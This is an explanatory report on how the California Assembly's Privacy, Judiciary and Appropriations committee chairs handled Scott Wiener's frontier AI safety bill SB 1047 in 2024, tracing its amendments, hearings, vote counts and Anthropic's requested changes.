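# How three California Assembly committee chairs handled SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–2025

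## The two bills, the three committees and the powers of a chair

SB 1047 and SB 53 were two California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the Legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Wiener followed it in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices. Newsom signed it that September.

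Both bills began in the state Senate and then had to pass the Assembly, the 80-member lower house. Three Assembly members chaired the committees that mattered most: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (Privacy and Consumer Protection), Ash Kalra (Judiciary) and Buffy Wicks (Appropriations). Many people assume these chairs weakened the bills under pressure from the technology industry. Whether that is right depends partly on what SB 1047 contained when it reached the Assembly and on how much a chair can do to a bill alone.

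### SB 1047 as it reached the Assembly

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly committees started from the June 5 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Nearly everything in it depended on the definition of "covered model". A model was covered if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. No such model existed yet. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power.

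Copies and modified versions of a covered model counted as "derivative models" and were exempt from most of the duties. But a model fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original counted as a separate model.

The bill addressed the danger that a model would have a "hazardous capability", meaning that it would make certain critical harms significantly easier to cause than they would be without it. These harms included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons causing mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million in damage. They also included damage on the same scale from a model autonomously doing things that would be crimes if a human did them, and other threats of comparable severity.

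A developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by claiming a "limited duty exemption". Before training began, the developer could determine, with "reasonable assurance", that the model would neither have a hazardous capability nor come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. The model had to perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a comparison model and be no more capable in general. The comparison model could be another exempt model or one below the threshold that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then certified the determination to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake complied with the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and switched the model off until it met the full requirements. A developer could also claim the exemption after training, based on test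 results.

Before training a model, developers without an exemption had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies on every computer controlled by the developer or by a computing cluster's operator. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that others held under a standard licence, meaning one that the developer had neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. This exclusion mattered to open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download. Before release, developers had to put safeguards in place, and they could not launch the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Afterwards, they had to certify their compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

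The certifications would go to a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division, funded by fees, would publish summaries of them, issue safety standards, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and run an optional accreditation scheme for outside auditors. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's enforcement section. Courts could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. They could also award damages, order a full shutdown, and order a developer to delete a model that had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. No penalties would apply to violations before 2026.

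Two other parts of the bill drew less opposition in the letters that staff quoted. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General or retaliate against those who did. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities. The bill also directed the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for safety research and "equitable innovation", but only if a later state budget funded it.

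In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it, often from the drafting stage. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Its main opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber objected that the bill regulated the technology itself instead of its high-risk uses, and that it exposed developers to liability for what other people did with their models. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered as "support if amended".

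### How an Assembly committee changes a Senate bill

A Senate bill that arrives in the Assembly goes first to the Rules Committee, where the leadership chooses which policy committees will examine it. If the leadership chooses two, the California State Assembly's *Glossary* calls the bill "double referred", and both committees must approve it for it to keep moving. SB 1047 was double referred on June 3, first to Privacy and Consumer Protection and then to Judiciary.

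Next the committee schedules a hearing, and its staff write an analysis. The analysis goes out under the chair's name, although the staff members who prepared it sign at the end. It explains the bill and existing law, lists the registered supporters and opponents, quotes some of their letters and sets out any amendments the committee wants. The bill's author has usually decided whether to accept those amendments before the hearing opens, and the public part can be brief. In the CalMatters transcript of the June 18, 2024 hearing, Wiener opens by thanking the chair and staff for their intensive work, then says, "I do accept the committee amendments outlined in the analysis".

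The committee then votes on a motion of "do pass as amended", which covers both the changes and the recommendation. Passage takes a majority of the committee's whole membership, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In the 11-member Privacy Committee, a bill needs six ayes. Nobody imposes the committee's amendments, but an author who refuses them may lose the chair's vote and the votes of members who follow the chair.

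Bills that would cost the state money go to one more committee, Appropriations, which is supposed to judge them on their fiscal effect. It sets the costly ones aside on its suspense file, then decides the whole list at one hearing, without debate on individual bills. Some pass, some pass with amendments and the rest die. Local News Matters' *Disappearing bills* (2024) counted 1,045 bills that died on the suspense files of the two houses in the 2023–24 session, and described the file as a place for bills that the ruling party wants to avoid for reasons of cost or politics. SB 1047 had already been through this process once in the Senate, where the appropriations committee put it on the suspense file on May 6, 2024 and released it with amendments ten days later.

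Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, told CalMatters, in a story that LAist republished, that policy committee chairs would bring her lists of bills they had been unable to kill themselves and wanted her to kill. If that is typical, the committee where a bill dies or is narrowed is a poor guide to who wanted that result.

### Committee amendments and author's amendments

The official record distinguishes two kinds of amendment at this stage. Committee amendments come from the committee or one of its members, and the committee adopts them by roll-call vote. The California State Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms* notes that they may be "hostile", meaning that the bill's author opposes them. Wiener accepted the committee amendments to his bills that are discussed here. Author's amendments come from the bill's author. When the author offers them before a hearing,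 the chair passes them to the Assembly's clerks, and the house adopts them without a hearing or a committee recommendation.

The June 5 version of SB 1047 contains substantial author's amendments, made before any Assembly committee had held a hearing on the bill. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener made them to address concerns that industry groups had raised. Until then, the bill had also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little computing it had used. The new text dropped that alternative and added the $100 million cost test. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this the one big change that "severely weakens" the bill.

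The two labels record who offered a change, not necessarily who wanted it. An author may offer amendments because a chair has asked for them in private, and the author or an opponent may have suggested a change that a committee writes up as its own. Lobbyists' letters to legislators would help show who wanted a change, but the Legislature does not post them. CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) reported that two bills to require this never received a hearing in the Assembly.

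### What a chair can and cannot do alone

The strongest power a chair holds alone is to deny a bill a hearing. Assembly committees used to hear almost any bill whose author wanted a hearing. According to PublicCEO, rules adopted by the Assembly at the start of the 2019 session explicitly let chairs choose whether to hear a bill, in line with then-Speaker Anthony Rendon's view that chairs should have more power. Republicans voted against the change. KQED reported that Jay Obernolte, then a Republican Assembly member, warned that chairs could now "essentially kill a bill by denying it a hearing", with no committee vote and no public testimony. Local News Matters counted 668 bills in 2023–24 that no committee chair ever brought up for a hearing.

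A chair directs the staff who write the committee's analysis of a bill, and so has a large say in which objections they take seriously and which amendments they propose. The chair also negotiates with the bill's author before the hearing, and both know that the chair doesn't have to hold one.

A chair cannot pass a bill alone or amend it without the committee's vote. The Rules Committee, not the chair, decides which bills go to each committee. The Speaker selects the chairs, and CalMatters (2024) observed that some legislative leaders give chairs more discretion than others do. A bill's author can abandon it if the amendments go too far, so a chair who wants some version of the bill to survive has reason to limit the changes.

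### The three chairs

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who represents the 16th District in the suburbs east of Oakland, chaired Privacy and Consumer Protection in both 2024 and 2025. Her own AI bill in 2024, AB 2930, addressed discrimination by automated decision systems. Consumer Watchdog reported that by the time the bill left Appropriations, it covered only employment, and no longer housing, health care or financial services.

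Ash Kalra, a San Jose Democrat who represents the 25th District, chaired the Judiciary Committee, which handles questions of liability and enforcement. His technology bills have mostly concerned workers. In 2022 he proposed limits on electronic monitoring in the workplace, and his AB 2602, which became law in 2024, restricts contracts that let a digital replica stand in for a performer.

Buffy Wicks, also a Democrat, chaired Appropriations and represents the 14th District, which includes Berkeley and part of Oakland. She co-wrote California's 2022 law on the design of online services that children use. In 2024 she carried AB 1949. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1949 (Wicks)* (2024) describes the bill as a ban on collecting or selling minors' personal information without consent.

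In 2024 Bauer-Kahan also sat on Judiciary and Wicks on Privacy, so each had a vote on SB 1047 in a committee that someone else chaired. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows Wicks voting aye in Privacy on June 18, two months before her own committee released the bill. Both women voted for it again on the Assembly floor, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

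The bill's course through the Assembly was as follows.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | Referral to two policy committees | Privacy first, then Judiciary |
| June 5 | Author's amendments | New text, with no committee vote |
| June 18 | Privacy and Consumer Protection | Passed as amended, 8–0, three Republicans not voting |
| July 2 | Judiciary | Passed as amended, 9–1, two members absent or not voting |
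| August 15 | Appropriations | Sent to the floor; amended text followed on August 19 |
| August 22 | Floor amendments | Final changes to the text |
| August 28 | Assembly floor | Passed, 48–16 |

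## The Privacy and Judiciary committees rewrite SB 1047, June and July 2024

Before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on June 18, its staff rewrote most of SB 1047's safety provisions and printed the new text, with the changes marked, in the committee analysis. Staff openly favoured the bill. They opened the analysis with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned of risks up to human extinction. They also called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and wrote that the amendments would "clarify and strengthen" it. Most of the amendments did, but the marked-up text also relaxes some duties that staff did not discuss in their explanation.

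### Amendments that made the bill stricter

The largest change deleted the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a "catch-22" because a developer had to certify before training that a model would be safe, but could find out only by training and testing it. The Chamber overstated the effect when it concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether, since a developer without an exemption could still train one under the full safety requirements.

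Staff nevertheless agreed with the Chamber that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not yet exist. In response, they abolished the exemption rather than making it easier to claim. They added that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the computing threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. The change made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

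The amendments made the bill's optional third-party audits mandatory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

Staff also objected to loose wording. The June 5 version directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After looking the word up in Merriam-Webster, staff decided that the clause arguably required developers only to try their best not to release such a model. The new text said that a developer "shall not" release one. The ban applied to commercial and public use, so a company could still use such a model internally after assessing the risk.

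The exemption for derivative models was a larger loophole because it also covered a developer's own copies. A developer could train a model, copy it unaltered onto different hardware and run the copy free of most of the bill's requirements. The amendments made developers responsible for derivatives as well as originals. They also replaced a definition of "developer" that excluded computing clusters. Staff had asked whether OpenAI would escape the bill by buying a cluster and using it only to train its next model. The new definition covered anyone who carried out the initial training of a covered model or a large enough fine-tune of one.

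Another amendment widened the bill's reach, although it looks like a concession. The June 5 version covered only harms that a model made significantly easier to cause. Staff reasoned that the bill might therefore not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. They replaced this limit with a narrower exclusion, for harm caused by a model providing information that was publicly accessible anyway. Wiener and the sponsors said they had always intended this.

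Staff called their own solution imperfect. It would in effect extend to advanced AI some of the protection that online services have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for the possibility that another AI system had put the dangerous information online. Wiener agreed to keep working on the clause.

### Amendments that eased the duties

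The shutdown requirement had alarmed open-source developers, who cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. The Chamber took up their complaint and objected that the existing exclusion for licensed copies was too hard to interpret. Staff redefined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and any derivatives that its developer controls. The new definition mostly clarified the existing exclusion. Staff also explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead of the model. They left the Chamber's larger complaint, about liability for what other people do with a model, to the Judiciary Committee.

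Two other changes loosened the requirements on developers. The June 5 version required them to implement industry best practices and safety guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The new text required them only to consider guidance from the two agencies and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The earlier version also barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Staff replaced this with a duty to take reasonable measures against such risks, so the firm prohibition now applied at release rather than before training.

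Staff narrowed one part of the definition of critical harm and broadened another. For a model acting on its own, only serious or violent felonies now counted, rather than any crime that injured people or affected property. But these felonies, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, could now qualify by causing either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where previously only the damage counted.

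### Who would set the thresholds

Staff thought the fixed computing threshold of 10^26 operations could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union had already set its threshold at that level. Models trained with 10^26 operations might also prove harmless, in which case the Frontier Model Division would waste time on them. The amendments therefore required the division to issue regulations updating the thresholds by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The existing thresholds would stay in force until the division issued the first update.

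The division could not change the $100 million cost threshold. Staff described this as a safeguard for smaller companies, but acknowledged that if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than $100 million to train and fall outside the bill until the Legislature changed the law.

Because the division would now decide which models the law covered and accredit the auditors who checked them, staff placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency. Subject to Senate confirmation, the governor would appoint three of the board's five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each. Staff hoped this mix would keep the division's work fair. The August amendments removed the division itself from the bill.

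The amendments replaced the old 25 percent rule for fine-tuning with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. Below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible. For the smallest covered model, this included modifications that used nearly a third as much computing as the original training, and staff doubted that anyone could answer for them.

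The staff used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. According to leaked specifications, which the staff warned might be unreliable, it was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model of a given size, training computation grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so this fine-tuning would take about one 65-millionth of the computation used in the original training. The bill's threshold was around 20 million times higher than that fine-tuning would require.

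The comparison shows how much other people could alter a model while its original developer remained responsible for it. Not every change in behaviour is dangerous, though, so the comparison does not establish how much fine-tuning would make a safe model unsafe. The committee kept the 3×10^25 figure and left the Frontier Model Division to adjust it from 2027, when there might be better evidence.

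### Bauer-Kahan's hearing on June 18

The opponents had little time to study the new text, and the Chamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, told the committee that her organisation was still reviewing the amendments, according to the CalMatters transcript. She credited staff with the most substantial changes so far and a more straightforward list of requirements, but said the changes did very little to address the Chamber's main concerns. She said the thresholds were still arbitrary, the division could now change them, and developers still faced severe penalties and liability for other people's misuse. She also argued that even the clarified shutdown duty might apply to uses of a model that were not dangerous.

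The other opposition witness ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego. He acknowledged that the bill would not cover his current model, but said the company might one day spend $100 million on training. He also feared that rules for the largest models would hold back the smaller companies that build on them. He argued that government should outlaw harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the underlying mathematics.

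Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat on the committee, asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener answered that lawmakers had waited on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the results. Irwin also doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the division's long list of tasks. To answer her question about testing, Wiener called on Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no position on legislation. Painter estimated that testing for the hazards in the bill took less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. For a $100 million model, that would be a single-digit percentage of the training cost.

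Bauer-Kahan spoke last. She said the committee had wanted a bill that people could understand and follow, which mattered to her as a former regulatory lawyer. She apologised for the short notice and said her staff had been sending emails late into the night. She said no one had complained to her directly about the definition of critical harm. If everyone agreed that such catastrophes were unacceptable, she argued, the question was whether the law should wait for the harm, as it usually does, or try to prevent it. She said many of the Chamber's members already did risk assessments, and she did not think it was too much to require them where the possible harm was catastrophic.

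Wiener had repeatedly called the bill "light touch". Bauer-Kahan said she didn't know that she would use those words, and called it "reasonable" instead. She asked the opponents why a risk assessment in California was unreasonable when companies operating in Europe would, she believed, have to do significantly more to comply with the EU AI Act. Daylami replied that the Chamber had not had time to compare the bill with the EU act, but that she had heard the bill went further in some respects. The Chamber preferred to see what came of federal standards first. Bauer-Kahan said she knew of no enforceable federal rule that the bill would conflict with. She conceded that she was no expert on the EU act and that the opponents' lack of time was a fair point.

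Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, also complained about the timing. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to make sense of the amendments. He praised the analysis and said Wiener's aim was not "crazy", but he wanted to hear from more of the companies affected.

The bill had only five votes on the first roll call, one short of a majority, so Bauer-Kahan left the vote open for absent members. It eventually passed 8–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists Patterson and two other Republicans, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, as not voting. Patterson and Hoover had both questioned Wiener, so they seem to have withheld their votes because of reservations rather than missed the vote because they were absent.

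### Kalra's hearing on July 2

Wiener had promised Bauer-Kahan's committee that he would work with Judiciary to restructure enforcement and expand whistleblower protections. The text that left her committee already allowed the Attorney General to sue when there was reasonable cause to believe that someone had violated the law. It made defendants jointly liable and required courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability. It also required developers to tell employees about their right to report violations, and let the Attorney General publish complaints when that served the public interest.

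At the July 2 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener accepted Judiciary's amendments on both subjects, along with technical corrections from the Privacy Committee. He said his office had worked them out in consultation with Kalra's committee. The bill kept its basic design, including enforcement by the Attorney General alone and certifications under penalty of perjury. A July 19 summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) listed unchanged computing and cost thresholds.

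The Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, said it was still analysing the liability amendments but expected its objections to remain. She compared the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody would use the engine in a dangerous car. Wiener replied that the law requires carmakers to design engines safely, even though it cannot prevent every misuse, and that his bill did not ask for a guarantee. The text from the Privacy Committee supports him on that last point. It required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and it defined the phrase as less than full or practical certainty.

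Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, testified for the bill. His work includes a test that measures whether AI models have knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction, but he told the committee that technical research was not enough without government policy and that companies needed an incentive to put safety first. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of several technology companies, warned that if the bill discouraged open-source development in California, everyone would be using foreign open-source models within a year, probably Chinese ones. Three of the six best open-source models already came from China, according to rankings by Chatbot Arena, a project from his university. He also expected researchers to leave for places with fewer restrictions.

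Kalra questioned Wiener rather than the opponents. He first noted that many companies had already voluntarily committed to similar or stricter standards. Wiener agreed and added that developers could already be sued over harm caused by their models.

Kalra then asked who would be liable once a developer had released a model openly. Wiener said that people could already sue open-source developers too, and pointed to the narrower shutdown duty. He also noted that the original developer was no longer responsible once someone had fine-tuned a model past a threshold. This was the same threshold of 3×10^25 operations that had troubled the Privacy Committee's staff, and most fine-tuning would fall far below it.

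Damon Connolly, a Democrat, pressed the opponents on whether the public should rely on voluntary promises when the possible harm was catastrophic. Stoica answered that the bill addressed hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund research into how models work and to publish credible benchmarks. Companies would then test their models under pressure from the public and their competitors, and lawmakers could make the tests mandatory if that failed. He added that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. Wiener responded that a massive number of people had died by the time car regulation arrived in the 1960s. Hendrycks said that, more recently, Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI and safety staff had left OpenAI.

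Stoica also argued that the bill tried to make models safer by limiting their cost and computing power, when safer products usually cost more to build. He misread the bill's thresholds, because they determined which developers had duties and did not cap what anyone could spend.

Patterson, who also sat on Judiciary, had by then heard from people all over the world and had come to think that developers should test their models and report the results. But he worried that the penalties were heavy-handed and might drive investment out of California. Wiener answered that the Attorney General had the resources to sue only in the most extreme cases, and that a developer would face a lawsuit only if it had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. But the bill, as it left the Privacy Committee, also allowed the Attorney General to seek court orders when there was an imminent threat to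 public safety.

Wiener had told Patterson on June 18 that the new liability would be much narrower than ordinary tort law, under which people can already sue over harmful products. But he had conceded that it would not replace tort law. Patterson now asked why, if people could already sue, the bill needed to involve the Attorney General at all. Wiener said the bill set out a specific duty to test, which should reduce the risk of harm and therefore of other lawsuits.

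Patterson also asked whether Newsom would support the bill. Wiener said he could not speak for the governor, but acknowledged that the bill needed Newsom's signature, because the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost 50 years.

Kalra had seconded the motion to pass the bill, and in closing he praised a six-page letter in which Wiener had answered the bill's critics. He noted that he represented San Jose and Wiener represented San Francisco, and that neither of them wanted to stifle the innovation in and between the two cities. He said the bill "strikes the appropriate balance in that regard."

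The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill by nine votes to one, and LegiScan lists the other two members as absent. The committee's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* lists nine Democrats and three Republicans as members, which suggests a vote along party lines. The Assembly adopted the new text on July 3 and sent the bill to Wicks's Appropriations Committee.

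## The Appropriations Committee and the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047

When SB 1047 reached Buffy Wicks's Appropriations Committee in July 2024, two policy committees had already settled its basic design, leaving the question of cost. In their analysis for the August 7 hearing, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), staff described the bill's duties and costs but proposed no amendments.

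### What the bill would cost

Most of the expected cost came from the new institutions. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the Frontier Model Division and the Board supervising it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The Department of Technology put CalCompute, the public computing cluster, at about $7.5 million in the first year and nearly as much in later years. Outside consultants would account for $6 million of the first-year cost. The department said it was hard to hire its own AI specialists because private employers often paid two or three times a state salary.

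The Department of Justice might need from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year for enforcement. Staff gave no figure for the courts or the Labor Commissioner. They noted that the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's budget adviser, forecast a structural deficit in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. On August 7 the committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file.

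### The August 15 hearing

Wicks opened the suspense hearing by describing a "pretty constrained budget environment" and saying the committee had to be "judicious" about which policy bills it moved forward, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). She then read out the results for a file of 315 bills, in alphabetical order by author and without debate. Some AI bills died, including one to create a state AI research hub.

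SB 1047 came up near the end of the hearing. Wicks announced that it would pass with "author's amendments" that altered the rules on reporting and audits and cut back the plans for CalCompute. She finished with "That's out on a B roll call", apparently shorthand for one of a few set vote patterns she used throughout. The recorded vote was 11–3, with Wicks and ten other Democrats in favor, three Republicans against and a fourth Republican not voting.

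Her description left out some of the largest changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and a new legal standard for developers. She told the audience that the text of most amendments would appear online the following Monday, August 19.

### What changed, and who had asked for it

The table compares the July 3 version of the bill with the August 19 version.

| Provision | July 3 | August 19 |
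|---|---|---|
| Yearly filing by developers | Certification under penalty of perjury, sent to the Frontier Model Division | Statement of compliance, sent to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harms |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division, supervised by the Board | No division; the Government Operations Agency issues guidance and regulations, subject to the Board's approval |
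| Civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3×10^25 operations, adjustable from 2027 | An added minimum of $10 million in computing costs, which no agency can change |
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2028, with non-binding state guidance for auditors | Yearly from 2026, with binding state rules for auditors |
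| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members |

Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, wrote to Wicks as chair of Appropriations on July 23 and copied Wiener. The letter is the clearest evidence of what a company wanted. Anthropic offered to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes listed in the letter, and warned that it might not if the Legislature made only some of them.

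Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to know which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and applying it to a first product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. It proposed requiring developers to write and publish a safety protocol but letting them choose its contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol had contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model. The company argued that the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop has no realistic way to prevent an attack, whereas an AI developer can train its system to refuse to help.

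Anthropic listed the removal of perjury and other criminal penalties among its minor requests. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had also objected to potential criminal liability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply.

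Anthropic had criticised SB 1047's requirement for tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. It wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding, after a catastrophe, whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care". The August text adopted that phrase and made the protocol's quality one factor in judging whether a developer had met the standard. But it went further than Anthropic had asked by requiring developers to take reasonable care from before training began, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

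Calvin described reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The change shifted the focus from what a protocol could assure to how the developer had behaved. It probably made the duty easier to meet, although the earlier standard had not demanded certainty either.

Anthropic asked the Legislature to eliminate the Frontier Model Division, arguing that it would have wide latitude and no experience of building frontier models. It suggested letting the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models, so that the law would apply to fewer models over time. The amendments gave the agency broader powers than Anthropic had suggested. The agency would update the definition of a covered model, issue safety guidance and write the rules for auditors.

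This change was also clearly connected to the budget, since the division accounted for much of the bill's estimated cost. It is less clear how much the change would have saved. The analysis of the August 19 text, also in CalMatters, replaced the estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year with an "unknown but potentially significant" cost to the agency.

The July 3 text let the Attorney General seek civil penalties for any violation starting in 2026, even if it had harmed nobody. The August amendments limited these penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, which met much of Anthropic's central demand. The change also brought the bill closer to Wiener's assurance at the Judiciary hearing that lawsuits would come only after a catastrophe.

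The July 3 text allowed a court to order a model changed, shut down, or deleted only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. According to Calvin, the new version no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies and relied on the ordinary rules for injunctions, which require a threat of irreparable injury. The Attorney General could therefore still seek a court order before any harm occurred.

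**Fine-tuning.** Anthropic wanted a fine-tuned model to count as a new one only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener's amendments used the $10 million figure without the percentage. For a model that cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's threshold would have been $50 million. Calvin presented the amendment as protection for open-source developers. The amendment also clarified that the duties applied only to someone whose own fine-tuning reached the threshold, regardless of any earlier fine-tuning by others.

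The amendments brought the first mandatory audits forward by two years and let the Attorney General seek penalties against auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations. Neither change appears among Anthropic's requests. Developers would also have to publish redacted audit reports. In its "support if amended" position, Oakland Privacy had asked for independent review of developers' safety claims, but it is not clear who proposed the earlier audit date.

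The Board's four new seats added expertise on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety. This change has a clearer origin in Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Privacy Committee, whose June analysis recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the Board's structure and responsibilities.

The same list of commitments included placing CalCompute within California's university system, and Calvin said the August version did this. But the bill first assigned a consortium in the Government Operations Agency to draft a framework for the cluster and report by January 1, 2026, if the Legislature provided the money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had wanted CalCompute to serve public universities, and the smaller initial task also suited a committee worried about spending.

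Another amendment tightened the exclusion for publicly accessible information, which the Privacy Committee's staff had called imperfect. The exclusion now applied only if an ordinary person could find the information reasonably easily. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieced together obscure virology papers to help someone release a bioweapon. Its developer could no longer rely on the exclusion just because each paper was public.

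### What Anthropic and other opponents did not get

Anthropic also won several smaller changes. The amendments removed the rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, and the requirement that developers specify their tests before training. They also let contractors use the developer's internal whistleblowing process instead of setting up their own.

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) listed its remaining concerns. Cloud computing companies would still have to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, which Anthropic thought duplicated federal rules. Developers would still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days Anthropic had requested. The company still thought the whistleblower protections were too broad, and it worried about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions and how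 the new rules for auditors would work in practice. The bill also kept its catch-all category of comparably grave harms, which Anthropic had wanted to remove.

Other opponents had asked for a different kind of bill. According to the Judiciary Committee's July analysis, BSA, a software trade group, wanted regulation to focus on dangerous applications such as autonomous weapons. Microsoft favoured voluntary safety measures for lower-risk uses. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener in an August 2 letter that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The amendments did not satisfy these objections, because the bill still regulated developers of the largest models regardless of how people used them.

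### Whose amendments were they?

Wicks and the bill's sponsors called the changes author's amendments. Wicks seems to have chosen the label deliberately, since she announced many other bills that day simply as passing "as amended". Calvin attributed the changes to Wiener's conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups.

Press reports gave Anthropic a larger role. Crouse (2024) named the company in her headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

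These accounts are compatible, because Wiener could offer amendments that a company had requested. The $10 million threshold and the transfer of powers to the Government Operations Agency are so similar to Anthropic's proposals that coincidence is unlikely. Anthropic may not have thought of them first, however, since its July letter could reflect discussions already under way. The letter also does not explain the earlier audits or the tighter exclusion for public information, which Anthropic had not requested.

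Much less is known about Wicks's role. She received Anthropic's letter, and her committee had the power to stop the bill. Anthropic evidently thought the committee could influence the text, because its letter referred to amendments "agreed to by the final committee". But neither the fiscal analysis nor the hearing transcript identifies any change that Wicks or her staff requested. Budget concerns could explain the loss of the division and the reduced plans for CalCompute, but they are a poor explanation for the new standard of care or the removal of perjury, which had little to do with state spending.

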